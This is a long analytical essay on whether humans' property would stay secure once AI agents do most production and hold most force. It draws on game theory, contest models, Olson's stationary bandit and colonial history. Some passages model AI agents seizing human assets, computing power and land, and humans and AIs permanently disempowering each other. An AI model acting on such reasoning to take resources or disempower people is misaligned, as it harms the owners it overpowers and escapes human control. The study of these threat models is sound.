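# Whether human property stays secure once AI agents do most of the producing

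## What it means to own something others could take

Suppose a woman has no job and no prospect of one because machines do all the work. She owns her flat and units in an index fund, which holds small stakes in every large listed company and passes the dividends on to its investors. These companies have no human staff. AI systems design the products, run the factories and keep the accounts. Whether she keeps her comfortable income depends on how those AI systems, or the people who command them, treat an owner who could not stop them from taking it.

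Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, define transformative AI as software that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people can, without human help. In their model, output needs physical capital (including computers and robots) and instructions for running it. Once AI can supply all the instructions, production no longer needs people, and the share of income going to physical capital rises towards 100 per cent. Wages stop being people's main source of income, so people have to live on what they own or what others transfer to them. The writer Dwarkesh argues that when AIs outcompete humans economically, humanity's entire stake in the future depends on the present system of laws, contracts and property rights surviving.

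A property claim is a right to an asset or its income that people expect others to respect, whether or not the owner could defend it. A land title is an entry in a register and a fund holding is a number in a database, so neither physically stops anyone from taking the property. They matter because other people act on them. Police remove a squatter, a bank lends against a flat, and a payments department sends a dividend to the owner and not to her neighbour. In this sense, ownership is a claim on other people's behaviour, and in the automated economy machines would do most of what those people do now.

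Legal title, the recognised right to an asset, is often separate from practical control, which is the ability to decide what happens to the asset, and from the income it yields. A landlord has the title and the rent while the tenant controls the front door. The separation is greater with the woman's fund. She has the income and a legal interest, but the fund's managers vote the shares and the companies' managers decide what the factories make. Like most savers, she gave up control willingly when she invested. Someone could therefore ruin her by stopping the dividends, without changing any register of ownership.

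### Which losses count as expropriation

Expropriation means taking an asset or its income from the owner without agreement or fair payment. Owners also lose out in ways that fall short of this, and it helps to see them side by side in the woman's case:

- Expropriation: a decree hands her fund units to the state, or to an AI-run firm, and she gets nothing for them.
- Taxation: the government takes a quarter of everybody's dividends, hers included, at a rate it announced beforehand.
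- Regulation: the city forbids her to let the flat to tourists, though she can still live in it or sell it.
- Inflation: her dividend is the same sum as last year and buys a tenth less.
- Dilution, the shrinking of an owner's share of total wealth although nobody has taken anything: her fund doubles in value while the world's wealth grows tenfold, so her share of the total falls to a fifth of what it was.
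- Fraud: a broker forges her signature and sells her units, and she can still sue the broker in a court that recognises the wrong.

Expropriation is hardest to distinguish from taxation, which also takes income without each payer's agreement. A tax differs because it applies by a general rule to everyone in the same position, leaves most of the value with the owner and pays for things the payers share. A 100 per cent tax on dividends that only humans had to pay would meet none of those tests, so it would be expropriation even if it were called a tax. Dwarkesh similarly suggests that AIs might put up with ordinary taxes but defect or move away if taxed at 99 per cent.

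Dilution and expropriation are also easy to confuse, because they can look the same in the aggregate figures. Growiec and colleagues write the after-tax income that a country's residents get from capital as

(1 − τ)(1 − ζ)rK,

where K is the stock of capital, r its rate of return, τ the tax rate and ζ the fraction of the capital that outsiders own. The outsiders may be foreigners or autonomous AI; for the residents' incomes, the economists note, it makes no difference which. A tax works through τ. Dilution and expropriation both push up ζ. If ζ rises because AI-run firms have built a great deal of new capital, K rises too, and the woman may be as well off as before or better. If ζ rises because existing capital has changed hands, some of it was hers. A falling human share of wealth is therefore weak evidence, taken alone, that anyone has robbed anybody.

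### Who produces, who holds force and who owns

In the full scenario, AI agents do nearly all productive work, including management and research. Weapons, policing and surveillance also run on AI, so AI agents or whoever gives them orders control most usable force. The dominant agents are the AI agents, or those who command them, that hold most of this productive capacity and force. Humans hold shares, land and pensions.

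Ownership is uneven, and the woman is luckier than most. The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues cite US figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in public companies. Most people would enter such an economy with a pension or a promise of state support, and few or no shares.

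A rentier lives on income from assets rather than work. The term covers a pensioner in a rented room as well as the idle rich, and in this economy it would cover nearly everyone with an income of their own. Today's rentiers differ from the woman in having leverage, the ability to make others worse off by fighting, striking, leaving or voting. She cannot fight an army of drones, and striking is pointless when nobody needs her work. If she emigrates, the flat and the factories stay behind. Her vote may not give her leverage either, because it binds only if those who hold force accept the result. That makes it another claim on other people's behaviour, much like her land title. If they stop accepting it, she becomes a weak claimant, meaning an owner who can neither fight for an asset nor withhold anything the dominant agents need.

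Two different parties might then take what she has. The first is AI agents acting for themselves, which would not need to hate her or want a flat. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that AI agents need resources whatever their goals, above all computing power, because they cannot run without it. The second is a human-led state that commands AI. A government, or a small group that has captured one, could order obedient systems to transfer her assets.

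The woman's loss is the same whoever takes her property, but the risk may differ, because a reason that restrains one taker can fail to restrain the other. One such reason is that robbers hold back for fear of being robbed next. This has some force in the world Guive describes in *The case for AI property rights*, where many AI agents own things and cannot fully predict one another. Guive accepts that it fails if a single AI overtakes everyone, since no other agents would be left to learn from the robbery. A ruler who commands all the machines is in much the same position.

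A human ruler with parents on pensions, supporters with savings, or a sense of shame may hesitate to seize property. AI agents acting for themselves might have no equivalent reason to hesitate. Training AI to obey its government protects owners from such agents, but it also lets the government seize property without finding soldiers and clerks willing to do it.

### What AI agents own in 2026

AI systems have no legal personhood in the US, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, but They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes*, so an AI wallet cannot own property, take on obligations or bear liability. Responsibility for a transaction must fall on a user, a developer or some other recognised party.

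The agents can still trade. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* notes that 49 of the 50 states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law. The act's definition of an "electronic agent", given in Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents*, covers any program that initiates an action without an individual's review. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* explains that such a program can form a contract on its user's behalf but not on its own.

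In September 2026 OpenAI launched personal assistants called Dots, which can browse, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user opens to them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). On 13 November it added a way to pay, which Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*. The user adds a card once, then reviews the items, the total and the card before each purchase and approves it with a fingerprint or face scan. The card network issues a substitute card number for the payment, so the agent never receives the real one. The user keeps the card's rewards and its protection in disputes. The money and the goods belong to the user at every step. OpenAI expects people eventually to hand purchases over entirely, within limits they set on spending, categories or time periods.

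Some agents also sell things. The owners of Andon Market, a San Francisco shop, gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna hired staff and placed some large, unnecessary orders. It has a good deal of practical control over the money but doesn't legally own any of it.

Proposals to change the law go further, though they still place people above the AI. Delaware officials have drafted a bill for an "artificial intelligence company" that an AI agent would run. The company could hold and sell property and be sued in its own name, but it would have a single human or corporate member (The Next Web, *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*, 2026). As of mid-November, nobody had introduced the bill in the legislature (Quinn, *Delaware wants to let AI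 run companies, as a test*, 2026). A Kentucky legislator is meanwhile proposing a law to confirm that AI cannot be a person (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026). Arbel and colleagues want something close to the Delaware model, an "A-corp" that humans own and AIs run. They acknowledge that a manager AI with wide permissions and bad goals could take the company's resources.

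The scenario is a projection. People still do most of the world's work, command its police and armies, and own its companies. AI agents have begun to control small amounts of assets, but they have no legal title to them.

### The dispute and the game theory behind it

Guive holds that property would stay secure even when humans are "pure rentiers", because AIs that took human property would weaken the property rights they themselves depend on. The economist Robin Hanson made a related argument in 2009, that people should care more about sharing law with future robots than about sharing values with them.

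On the other side, according to the gradual disempowerment thesis, institutions look after people because they need people's work, taxes and support, and will gradually stop serving human interests once they no longer need these. A reader who answered Dwarkesh made a historical version of this argument, saying that groups that kept their political power after losing all their economic power seem rare or nonexistent.

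Both sides are predicting an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by changing course alone. Driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. It can be an equilibrium for agents to respect property titles because violators get punished, or for every agent to take what it can because others will take whatever it leaves.

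Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, think today's legal rules push humans and AIs towards conflict (Salib and Goldstein 2026). In their models, the two sides are likely to face a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had attacked. Attacking here means permanently disempowering or destroying the other side. They propose letting AIs make contracts, hold property and go to court, so that each side has something to gain from continuing to deal with the other.

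When the same parties keep meeting and each can respond to what the other did before, they are in a repeated game. Taking the other's property may be profitable in a single encounter, but not if it ends a profitable relationship. How much a party values that relationship depends on how much it discounts future gains, which means valuing them less than the same gains today, either from impatience or because they may never arrive.

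Suppose an AI firm earns 5 a year from its dealings with the woman, starting now, but could instead seize her fund for a one-off gain of 60 and earn nothing from her after that. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of 1 received next year. The yearly earnings are worth 5/(1 − δ) in total. This is 100 when δ = 0.95, so the firm leaves her alone, but only 50 when δ = 0.90, so it takes the fund. The firm gains more by taking the fund whenever δ is below about 0.917.

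The firm's patience protects her only while seizing her property would lose it the 5 a year it earns from her. Guive observes that Salib and Goldstein assume AIs will want to buy human labour, but in a fully automated economy nobody wants hers. If the firm earned only 1 a year from her, it would hold back only if its discount factor were above 0.983. If it earned nothing, it would not hold back however patient it was, unless the way other parties, human or AI, would respond to the seizure gave it a reason to.

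## What weak owners keep when only force decides

Even if no court hears the woman's complaint, no other agent is alarmed by the seizure, and the stronger party wants no further dealings with her, she does not always lose everything. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) models such an economy, with a fixed stock of goods and a ranking of agents by strength that everyone knows. A stronger agent can take whatever a weaker one holds without using up any resources, and the weak cannot form alliances. The jungle is in equilibrium when no agent could get a bundle of goods it prefers by combining its own goods with those of a weaker agent or with unclaimed goods.

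In equilibrium, the strongest agent gets its favourite bundle from all the goods, the next strongest gets its favourite from what remains, and so on down to the weakest. One of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples has two agents and three goods, with 1 unit of the first good, 2.5 of the second and 2 of the third. Each agent can consume at most 3 units in total. The stronger agent likes variety and takes one unit of each good, which uses up the scarce first good. The weaker agent gets the remaining 1.5 units of the second and 1 unit of the third.

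The weaker agent gets anything only because the stronger agent already has all it can consume. Piccione and Rubinstein accept that without a limit on consumption the strongest agent would take everything. They defend the limit by arguing that people can physically consume only so much. They acknowledge that people also want wealth for status and influence, but say that those desires work differently and that standard market models ignore them too.

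The defence works better against humans who want food than against the dominant agents. A ruler who commands AI can eat only so much but may want unlimited influence. If AI agents acting for themselves have goals that can use any amount of computing power, they will never have enough. An AI that wants only to run one factory well would soon have all it needs. A lot therefore depends on what the strong want, and on whether that includes the particular things she owns. A machine may have no use for her flat, but it probably does for the land and electricity behind her fund.

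A weak owner's holdings in Piccione and Rubinstein's jungle model are not really property, because prior ownership has no effect on the result. The model replaces a market model's list of who owns what with a ranking of strength. She would keep her flat if nobody stronger wanted it, and she could move into a weaker neighbour's flat on the same terms. Her holdings may also shrink needlessly once the model includes production. Piccione points out that a strong agent might satisfy itself with a mix of inputs that leaves the weak worse off than another mix would have, because their welfare doesn't enter its choice.

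### When taking costs something

In practice, fighting uses up resources, and economists account for this in contest models. Jack Hirshleifer, who developed many of these models from the 1980s onwards, had each side divide its resources between producing things and fighting over them.

In the standard case, two sides fight over a prize worth V. The strong side buys x units of force at a cost of s each and the weak side buys y units at w each. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of all the force in the field. The weak side's expected gain is then

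Vy/(x + y) − wy.

It keeps adding force until one more unit costs as much as it brings in, which happens when Vx/(x + y)² = w. The same reasoning for the strong side gives Vy/(x + y)² = s. Dividing the first equation by the second gives x/y = w/s, so the weak side's chance of winning is

y/(x + y) = s/(s + w).

If force costs the woman 99 times what it costs her opponent, her chance of winning is 1/(1 + 99), or 1 per cent. If the fund is worth 100,000, her expected winnings are 1,000, but she spends 990 on the fight, so her expected net gain is 10. Her opponent also spends 990 and has an expected net gain of 98,010.

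Both would do better to settle than to fight. Fighting would lose the taker 1,990 on average, through possible defeat and the expense of the fight, so it is no worse off leaving her any amount up to that. She gains from any offer above 10. If the taker can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, she gets barely more than 10. The expense of fighting gives the taker a reason to leave her a small payment, but she still loses the fund.

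Weak sides sometimes do better than this. In *The Paradox of Power* (1991), Hirshleifer showed that the poorer side often gains ground because it has less to lose by neglecting production, and so puts a larger share of its resources into fighting. The effect fades as superior force becomes more decisive, so it is less likely to help an owner facing drones. Owners can do better still in Grossman and Kim's *Swords or Plowshares?* (1995). Their model separates weapons, which take property, from fortifications, which protect it. When fortifications are effective enough, owners build so many that nobody buys weapons, and property is secure without courts. This may not help people whose property is an entry in somebody else's database, because it is hard to see how they could fortify it.

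### The threat of sabotage

An owner who is sure to lose might still deter a taker by threatening serious damage. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi pointed to insurgencies, in which groups with no hope of winning outright have done great damage to stronger ones. He said humans could blow up things the AIs want "on our way out". The host, Daniel Filan, added that richer AIs would have more to destroy, though they might also be far better at guarding it. Assadi did not put much weight on the deterrence argument.

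In the example above, she would have to threaten more than 98,010 worth of damage, and the taker would have to believe her. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) gives a simple model of when such threats are believable. An AI that cares nothing for humans wants zinc that humans own. It can buy the zinc or steal it, and if it steals, the humans can punish it at some loss to themselves or let the matter drop. Suppose the AI gains 4 by buying and 10 by stealing unpunished, but loses 5 if it steals and the humans punish it. It should expect punishment only if punishing hurts the humans less than putting up with the theft. With these numbers, it will buy if it thinks the chance of punishment is above 40 per cent.

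Thompson's humans have a good reason to punish the AI, because they get the zinc back. They also still have a government that can fine the AI or cap its electricity, which makes them much stronger than the woman. Blowing up a data centre would be a terrible risk for nothing, because it would not bring back her fund. A taker that works this out beforehand can ignore the threat. People do sometimes take revenge even when it ruins them, so the threat isn't quite empty, but it then depends on how angry people are and how many of them would act.

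The capacity for sabotage can also backfire, because it gives the strong a reason to disarm the weak early. Guive told Filan that if humans committed a lot of terrorism against AIs, the outlook for humans would be poor, because even AIs with a general interest in secure property might decide to get rid of them. The threat of sabotage probably works better against a human-led state, whose rulers have bodies and live among the people they would be robbing. An AI agent with copies running in several places would lose less in any one explosion.

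### Buying land and seizing it

The history of how the United States acquired its territory is a reasonable test of these models, because the owners' power to resist changed enormously within a century. *Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994) treats each dispute over Indigenous land as a choice between fighting and bargaining. According to The American Conservative's summary, the choice depended on the relative costs of the two. Better weapons on one side make fighting more likely, while land rights that neighbouring tribes recognise make a purchase easier to arrange.

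The record roughly fits. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports that treaties with Indian tribes far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, and that battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. The Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*, a polemic against federal policy, cites Anderson and McChesney as the source for its figure of some $800 million spent on buying Indian land by the twentieth century.

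Their main explanation for the change is the standing army. Settlers who wanted a tribe's land once had to fight for it themselves or turn out with the local militia, which gave them a strong reason to bargain instead. A professional army let them, and later the railway companies, pass the cost of fighting on to taxpayers. It also created officers whose careers went better in wartime. The people pressing for war could then gain from it even when the country as a whole lost.

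The dates fit this theory only loosely. Reason dates the standing army to the Mexican War of the 1840s and the Independent Institute to 1865. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?*, a short summary of the article, puts the end of the mostly peaceful period around 1830, before either date. The government could also raise large forces earlier than the theory suggests. Access Genealogy lists 41,122 US soldiers in the Florida war of the 1830s. The standing army surely made seizure easier for those who wanted it, but something else had begun to change before it existed.

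*Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy* (Carlos, Feir and Redish) describes why the early federal government chose to buy Indigenous land. In 1790 the new republic had little money and feared an invasion from Canada. Indigenous nations could ally with a European power, and their archers could shoot faster and more accurately than men with guns. The government concluded that buying land was cheaper than seizing it. Thomas Jefferson, then secretary of state, wrote in 1792 that a war on behalf of a few settlers intruding on Indigenous land would cost other Americans a thousand times what the intruders' settlements were worth. He preferred to send troops against the intruders.

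That advantage faded as the settler population grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870. Carlos and her co-authors estimate that even sparse settlement in a neighbouring county made a nation more likely to give up land in a given decade. Treaty wording became harsher over the century, and in 1871 Congress stopped making treaties. After that the government could take land by statute or presidential order, well before the Dawes Act of 1887 began dividing reservations into individual plots.

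Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, think the treaty years should not count as a time when a stronger party respected property. They object that Anderson and McChesney treated raiding and trading as alternatives, even though settlers used violence to get better terms of trade. In their model, the settlers first choose how much violence to use, including killing, driving off game and spreading disease. The Indigenous nation decides how hard to resist. The settlers then offer a price for the land, and if the nation refuses, war determines who has it.

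Violence is profitable because it lowers the price a nation will accept for its land. A nation with an even chance of winning a war should refuse any price below about half of what the land is worth to it, minus what the war would cost it. If its chance falls to 5 per cent, that half becomes about a twentieth. A costlier war lowers the price further. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, tested the idea on US treaties and concluded that the government had used its military superiority to pay less. A purchase on such terms is partly a seizure, like the settlement in which the woman signs away her fund for a little over 10 without any fighting.

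Signed treaties did not always bind the stronger party either. Carlos and colleagues recount that in 1851 more than 100 Native nations in California agreed to give up about 66.5 million acres and keep 8.5 million. The Senate refused to ratify the 18 treaties and hid them, and the nations lost the land without compensation. One of California's senators said that some of the promised reservations contained minerals, and that once miners wanted them "the whole Army of the United States could not expel the intruders".

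### Cherokee removal

The United States expelled the Cherokee from Georgia in the 1830s, even though they had done almost everything one could ask of a weaker party that hoped to keep its land. Under the policy associated with Jefferson, the government encouraged tribes to start farming with modern methods so that they would need much less land and could sell the rest. Guive describes this as a "semi-coerced sale" that mixed inducements with threats. The Cherokee took up modern farming and adopted a system of government modelled on the American one.

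Guive does not accept that Cherokee removal shows the strong gain by robbing the weak. He thinks Andrew Jackson's government broke its agreements out of racism and because it lacked the police to keep white settlers off Cherokee land. The policy then did Americans serious harm, because tribes further west had less reason to trust US promises and the Indian Wars got worse. Jefferson's plan would have secured most of the land more cheaply. If removal was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, we can learn little from it about AIs that judge their own interests better than Jackson did.

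Filan objected that Jefferson's plan was a partial expropriation. Guive accepted that it was economically rational, but not that it was just. So a strong party that calculates perfectly might still take a good part of what the weak own. Filan also worried that restraint could easily break down. Suppose robbing humans is a poor idea for every AI, but each has a 0.5 per cent chance of trying it anyway. If 200 such AIs act independently, the chance that at least one tries is about 63 per cent, and after the first robbery the others have less reason to hold back. Guive found this somewhat concerning and suggested that AIs might police one another, as the United States should have policed its settlers. Filan replied that the United States could hardly have policed Jefferson, who was its president.

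Carlos and colleagues' account only partly supports Guive's reading. Cherokee land was cultivated and productive, and prospectors found gold on part of it in the early 1830s, so Georgia and its settlers stood to gain a lot from taking it. Much of the burden fell on federal taxpayers and on whoever later had to fight the western tribes. Removal could therefore be a bad choice for the United States and still a sensible one for the people who pushed it through. The same problem affects claims about what "the AIs" would find rational, since those who gain from a seizure may not be those who bear its consequences.

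Squatters kept their land partly because there were too few police to remove them, but also because the government had less and less interest in stopping them. Congress authorised the use of troops against squatters in 1807, but the government rarely sent any. Squatters became numerous enough to matter politically, and from 1830 Congress passed laws giving them the first right to buy the land they had occupied.

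Tribes went on ceding land after the removal, despite the damage to American credibility. In the 1,855 counties that Carlos and colleagues track, the share where a nation had given up some land rose from 65 per cent around 1830 to 92 per cent around 1860. Battles also became more common, as Guive's argument predicts, but the army and the settler population were growing too, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the fighting came from distrust.

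Removing the Cherokee also took relatively few soldiers. Access Genealogy gives 3,926, less than a tenth of its figure for Florida, where the Seminoles fought. Most of the Seminoles also lost their homes, but a few hundred held out in swamps that hardly anyone else wanted. Michigan's Indigenous communities refused to move west, and only 651 of their roughly 8,000 people went. Carlos and colleagues think these communities succeeded largely because the soil and climate made their land less attractive than Georgia's. In both places the weak kept roughly what Piccione and Rubinstein's model predicts, the land that stronger people wanted least.

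### Tasmania

Guive considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which a conqueror took everything and gained by it. Rising seas cut the island off about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost much of its technology, perhaps including the ability to make fire, though anthropologists dispute that. When Europeans arrived around 1800, the gap in capability was enormous, and the Tasmanians had never shared a legal or property system with them. In Guive's account, the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with, and the colonists killed most of them in a brief war and sent the rest to a penal colony, where they gradually died out.

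Historians disagree about how this ended. The Tasmanians killed more than 200 colonists in the fighting of the 1820s and early 1830s. In 1830 the governor sent some 2,000 soldiers, settlers and convicts across the island in a line to drive them out, but they captured only two people. The government's envoy, George Augustus Robinson, talked most of the remaining bands into leaving. Henry Reynolds argues in *Fate of a Free People* (1995) that they left under an agreement. Exiles on Flinders Island made the same claim in an 1846 petition to Queen Victoria, insisting that they had given up their country freely and were not prisoners. Descendants of the Tasmanians still live in the state.

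If Reynolds is right, negotiation was possible, and the Tasmanians' resistance made it worthwhile for the colonists. Resistance won the Tasmanians promises but not the return of their land, because once they were on Flinders Island they could not hold the British to any agreement. Bargaining theorists call this a commitment problem, meaning that a party cannot bind its future self to honour a deal. Any settlement between humans and much stronger AIs would face the same problem unless the humans kept some leverage after signing.

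Filan pressed Guive on the capability gap, since AIs will presumably be that far ahead of humans one day. Guive answered that by then humans and AIs would have shared a property system for a long time, and that the danger is greatest if a powerful society of AIs appears suddenly and apart from ours. The Cherokee are an awkward case for this answer, because they lost their land despite being much closer to the American legal system than the Tasmanians ever were to the British one. They had treaties and a written constitution, and they took Georgia to the Supreme Court. In 1832 the court held that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Three years later a minority of Cherokee signed a removal treaty that was invalid under both Cherokee and US law, and the army enforced it.

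### Conquerors who left owners in place

Guive is right that conquerors usually stop short of taking everything. Filan pointed out that the Romans enslaved people when they took a city by force, but agreed that they did not take all the land in Gaul. In Mexico, Aztec royals joined the Spanish nobility after the conquest of 1521, and the city of Tlaxcala kept some of its lands. In India, several dynasties kept their estates and titles until after the British left.

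These owners were weaker than their conquerors, but they had bargaining power because the conquerors needed them. Tlaxcala had supplied thousands of warriors for the attack on the Aztec capital. The very few Spaniards relied on local nobles to organise labour and collect tribute from people who already obeyed those nobles. In 1526 Hernán Cortés granted Isabel Moctezuma, a daughter of the last emperor to rule before the war, the town of Tacuba, whose inhabitants had to give her labour and tribute. Guive gives a similar reason for the treatment of the Aztec royals, saying it made the territory easier to run. According to Guive, even the Mongols gave up a plan to turn China into pasture when an adviser pointed out that they could tax the Chinese instead.

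The British treated India's princes better as they came to need them more. In the decade before 1857, the East India Company annexed several princely states, some because their rulers had died without natural heirs. Then much of northern India rebelled. Most princes stayed loyal or neutral, and several sent troops to help the British. In 1858 the Crown promised to respect the princes' rights and stopped annexing their states. Hyderabad was the largest state to benefit. Its ruler, the Nizam, had supported the British in 1857, and his successors kept their throne for as long as the Raj lasted. The British left in August 1947, and thirteen months later the Indian army took Hyderabad in less than a week.

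## When a stronger party gains by leaving owners alone

The Nizam kept his throne as long as the British needed princes who would side with them. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) that most rulers stop short of taking everything because they need something more ordinary, people who produce things worth taxing. His example was China in the 1920s, where people seem to have preferred the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang, who taxed them heavily, to the bandits he drove off.

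A roving bandit takes all he can carry, because the next gang will get whatever he leaves. People who expect such raids produce little. A stationary bandit holds his territory and keeps other thieves out, so he can also tax next year's harvest. He collects more over the years by taking a predictable share, which leaves people a reason to sow. He also gains by preventing murders and by paying for anything else that raises his tax revenue by more than it costs. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

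### The taker's best tax rate

Suppose people would produce 100 if nobody taxed them, and their output falls in proportion to the tax rate t. Output is then 100(1 − t), and the ruler's revenue is

100t(1 − t).

His best rate is 50 per cent, which brings in 25. At 40 or 60 per cent he gets 24, and at 100 per cent he gets nothing because nobody works. His restraint serves his own interest and still leaves people with only 25 of the 100 they could have produced. He takes another 25, and the other 50 is never produced.

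If output does not depend on the owners at all, revenue is simply 100t and the best rate is 100 per cent.

Most real cases lie between the two. Let a be the fraction of output that would disappear if owners kept nothing, and assume that output falls in a straight line as the rate t rises. Revenue is then 100t(1 − at), which is highest at t = 1/(2a). The best rate for the ruler is 50 per cent when a is 1 and about 67 per cent when a is 0.75. It reaches 100 per cent when a is 0.5, so the ruler would take everything even though half of all output still depended on the owners. The straight line is a crude assumption, and another curve would move the threshold, but owners could lose this protection well before they became useless.

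Olson calls the ruler's stake in total output an "encompassing interest". A ruler who receives a third of any rise in national income will keep paying for roads and courts until the last dollar he spends adds only three dollars to that income. A governing majority has a larger stake, because its members earn wages and profits as well as receiving tax money. McGuire and Olson (1996) prove in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* that such a majority takes less than an autocrat would, and that it redistributes nothing to itself if it earns a large enough share of market income.

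AI agents that earned most of the world's income would be in a similar position, since a general tax on capital would fall mainly on them. This would help the woman with the index fund only if the agents couldn't tax human owners separately. A ruler who took all the output of automated factories would have the most encompassing interest possible, but that would give him a reason to look after the factories, not her.

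Even productive people are safe only if the ruler expects to stay in power long enough to gain more by taxing them than by seizing what they own. If a factory is worth 100 and pays 6 a year in tax, a ruler who expects ten more years in power would collect only 60, so he gains more by seizing it. He can promise not to, but Olson points out that no judge in an autocracy can hold him to it. Herschel Grossman and Suk Jae Noh find that the lowest tax rate a ruler can credibly promise depends on how much he cares about future revenue, which depends on how stable his position is.

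Olson's theory also assumes that rulers calculate what they stand to gain. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Stalin and Mao were stationary enough but did not act to maximise profit. This is a fair objection to any prediction about a human-led state, and AI agents with strange goals might not fit the theory much better.

### Investors who can stop investing

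Jonathan Thomas and Tim Worrall made this argument more precise in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (1994). In their model, a foreign company invests in a country whose government can seize the output whenever it likes, and no court can stop it. After a seizure, the company never invests there again. Any agreement between them therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each side keeps to it only because it would do worse by breaking it.

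In a simplified version, a mine produces 100 a year and the company pays the government 20 of it. Seizing the output brings in 100 once and nothing afterwards, so the government leaves the mine alone if its discount factor δ is at least 0.8. Thomas and Worrall show that in the best agreements, the company at first invests less than it would under secure property rights, so there is less to steal, and it delays the government's rewards, so that the government always has something to lose. Investment then grows over time.

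All this assumes that the mine is worthless to the government without the company. Suppose instead that the government could run it alone and make w a year from the second year onwards. It now leaves the company alone only if

20/(1 − δ) ≥ 100 + δw/(1 − δ).

If w is 10, the government needs a discount factor of about 0.89, instead of 0.8, to leave the mine alone. If w is 20, no discount factor below 1 is high enough, because even at a fifth of its former output the mine would earn the government as much as the company had been paying. The company could offer more, but only until the mine stopped being worth its investment. If the government could run the mine as well as the company did, it would leave the mine alone only if the company were already handing over everything the mine produced.

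The woman is in this last position. Her money went into the factories years ago, and AI systems run them. She still invests part of her dividends in new machines through the fund, but whoever seized the fund could reinvest all the dividends, including the part she now spends on food.

### War Communism

Economists often cite Soviet Russia as proof that seizure destroys output. Under War Communism, from 1918 to 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry, banned private trade in grain and sent armed detachments to collect farmers' surpluses. Alec Nove's *An Economic History of the USSR* puts factory output in 1920 at about 14 per cent of its 1913 level. Andrei Markevich and Mark Harrison, in *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery* (2011), estimate that average income had fallen to less than half its pre-war level by 1919. The grain harvest fell from 80 million tonnes in 1913 to 46 million in 1920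 and 38 million in 1921, and millions died in the famine that followed.

Lost incentives must explain some of this. The government's grain target for 1920–21 was 6.9 million tonnes, only about 15 per cent of the harvest. But officials were supposed to take whatever a family did not need, so the tax on an extra sack was close to 100 per cent. In March 1921 the government in effect adopted the policy of a stationary bandit. It replaced requisitioning with a fixed tax, set at 3.9 million tonnes of grain for that year, and let farmers sell what was left. By 1925 the harvest was back above 70 million tonnes.

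The civil war, which ended only months before the policy changed, also explains a lot. Armies had taken men and horses from the farms. The Bolsheviks were cut off for long periods from the coal of the Donbas and the oil of Baku, and factories that ran out of fuel would have stopped no matter who owned them. Drought then struck in 1920 and 1921.

Nove's figures offer a rough way to separate these causes in farming. The area under crops fell by about 14 per cent between 1913 and 1921, from 105 million hectares to 90 million, while the harvest fell by more than half. Farmers who expect to lose their surplus should sow less, so the modest fall in sowing suggests that drought and the loss of horses and labour caused much of the fall in the harvest. This evidence is not conclusive, because discouraged farmers also tend their crops less carefully, and some hid fields from the officials who compiled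 the statistics. The collapse is therefore good evidence that seizure can reduce output, but a poor basis for estimating by how much.

The change of policy in 1921 also shows who benefits from a ruler's interest in output. Farmers got a lower tax because the government needed the next harvest. The landlords who had lost their estates without compensation in 1917 played no part in producing that harvest, and they did not get their land back. Foreign holders of the tsars' bonds, which the Bolsheviks had repudiated in 1918, did a little better. At the Genoa conference in 1922, Soviet delegates were willing to discuss the old debts in return for new loans, which the bondholders' countries could provide even if the bondholders themselves were only waiting for their interest.

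### Trade between humans and AIs

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI. It models humans and AIs as playing a prisoner's dilemma once. Each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack.

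Promising not to delete AIs might not be enough to prevent this. In Salib and Goldstein's model, humans who made such a promise would still exploit AI labour, but would have to leave the AIs with more than the 1,000 that AIs could get by fighting. Humans would also need to keep more than 3,000, or they would do better not to exploit the AIs at all. Both conditions can hold if attacking a passive opponent yields 5,000 to divide, but not if it yields only 3,999, in which case the two sides go back to fighting. AIs would also have reason to doubt the promise, because keeping it costs humans money.

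Contracts work differently because both sides gain from them. Salib and Goldstein suppose that an AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing power, and that each such deal is worth 3 to each side. Without courts, a buyer gains more by taking the goods without paying, so nobody trades. If AIs can make enforceable contracts, cheating is no longer worthwhile. AIs also need property rights, so that their owners can't confiscate what they earn, and the right to sue anyone who damages them. After 1,667 deals, each side would have gained 5,001, more than it could get by attacking.

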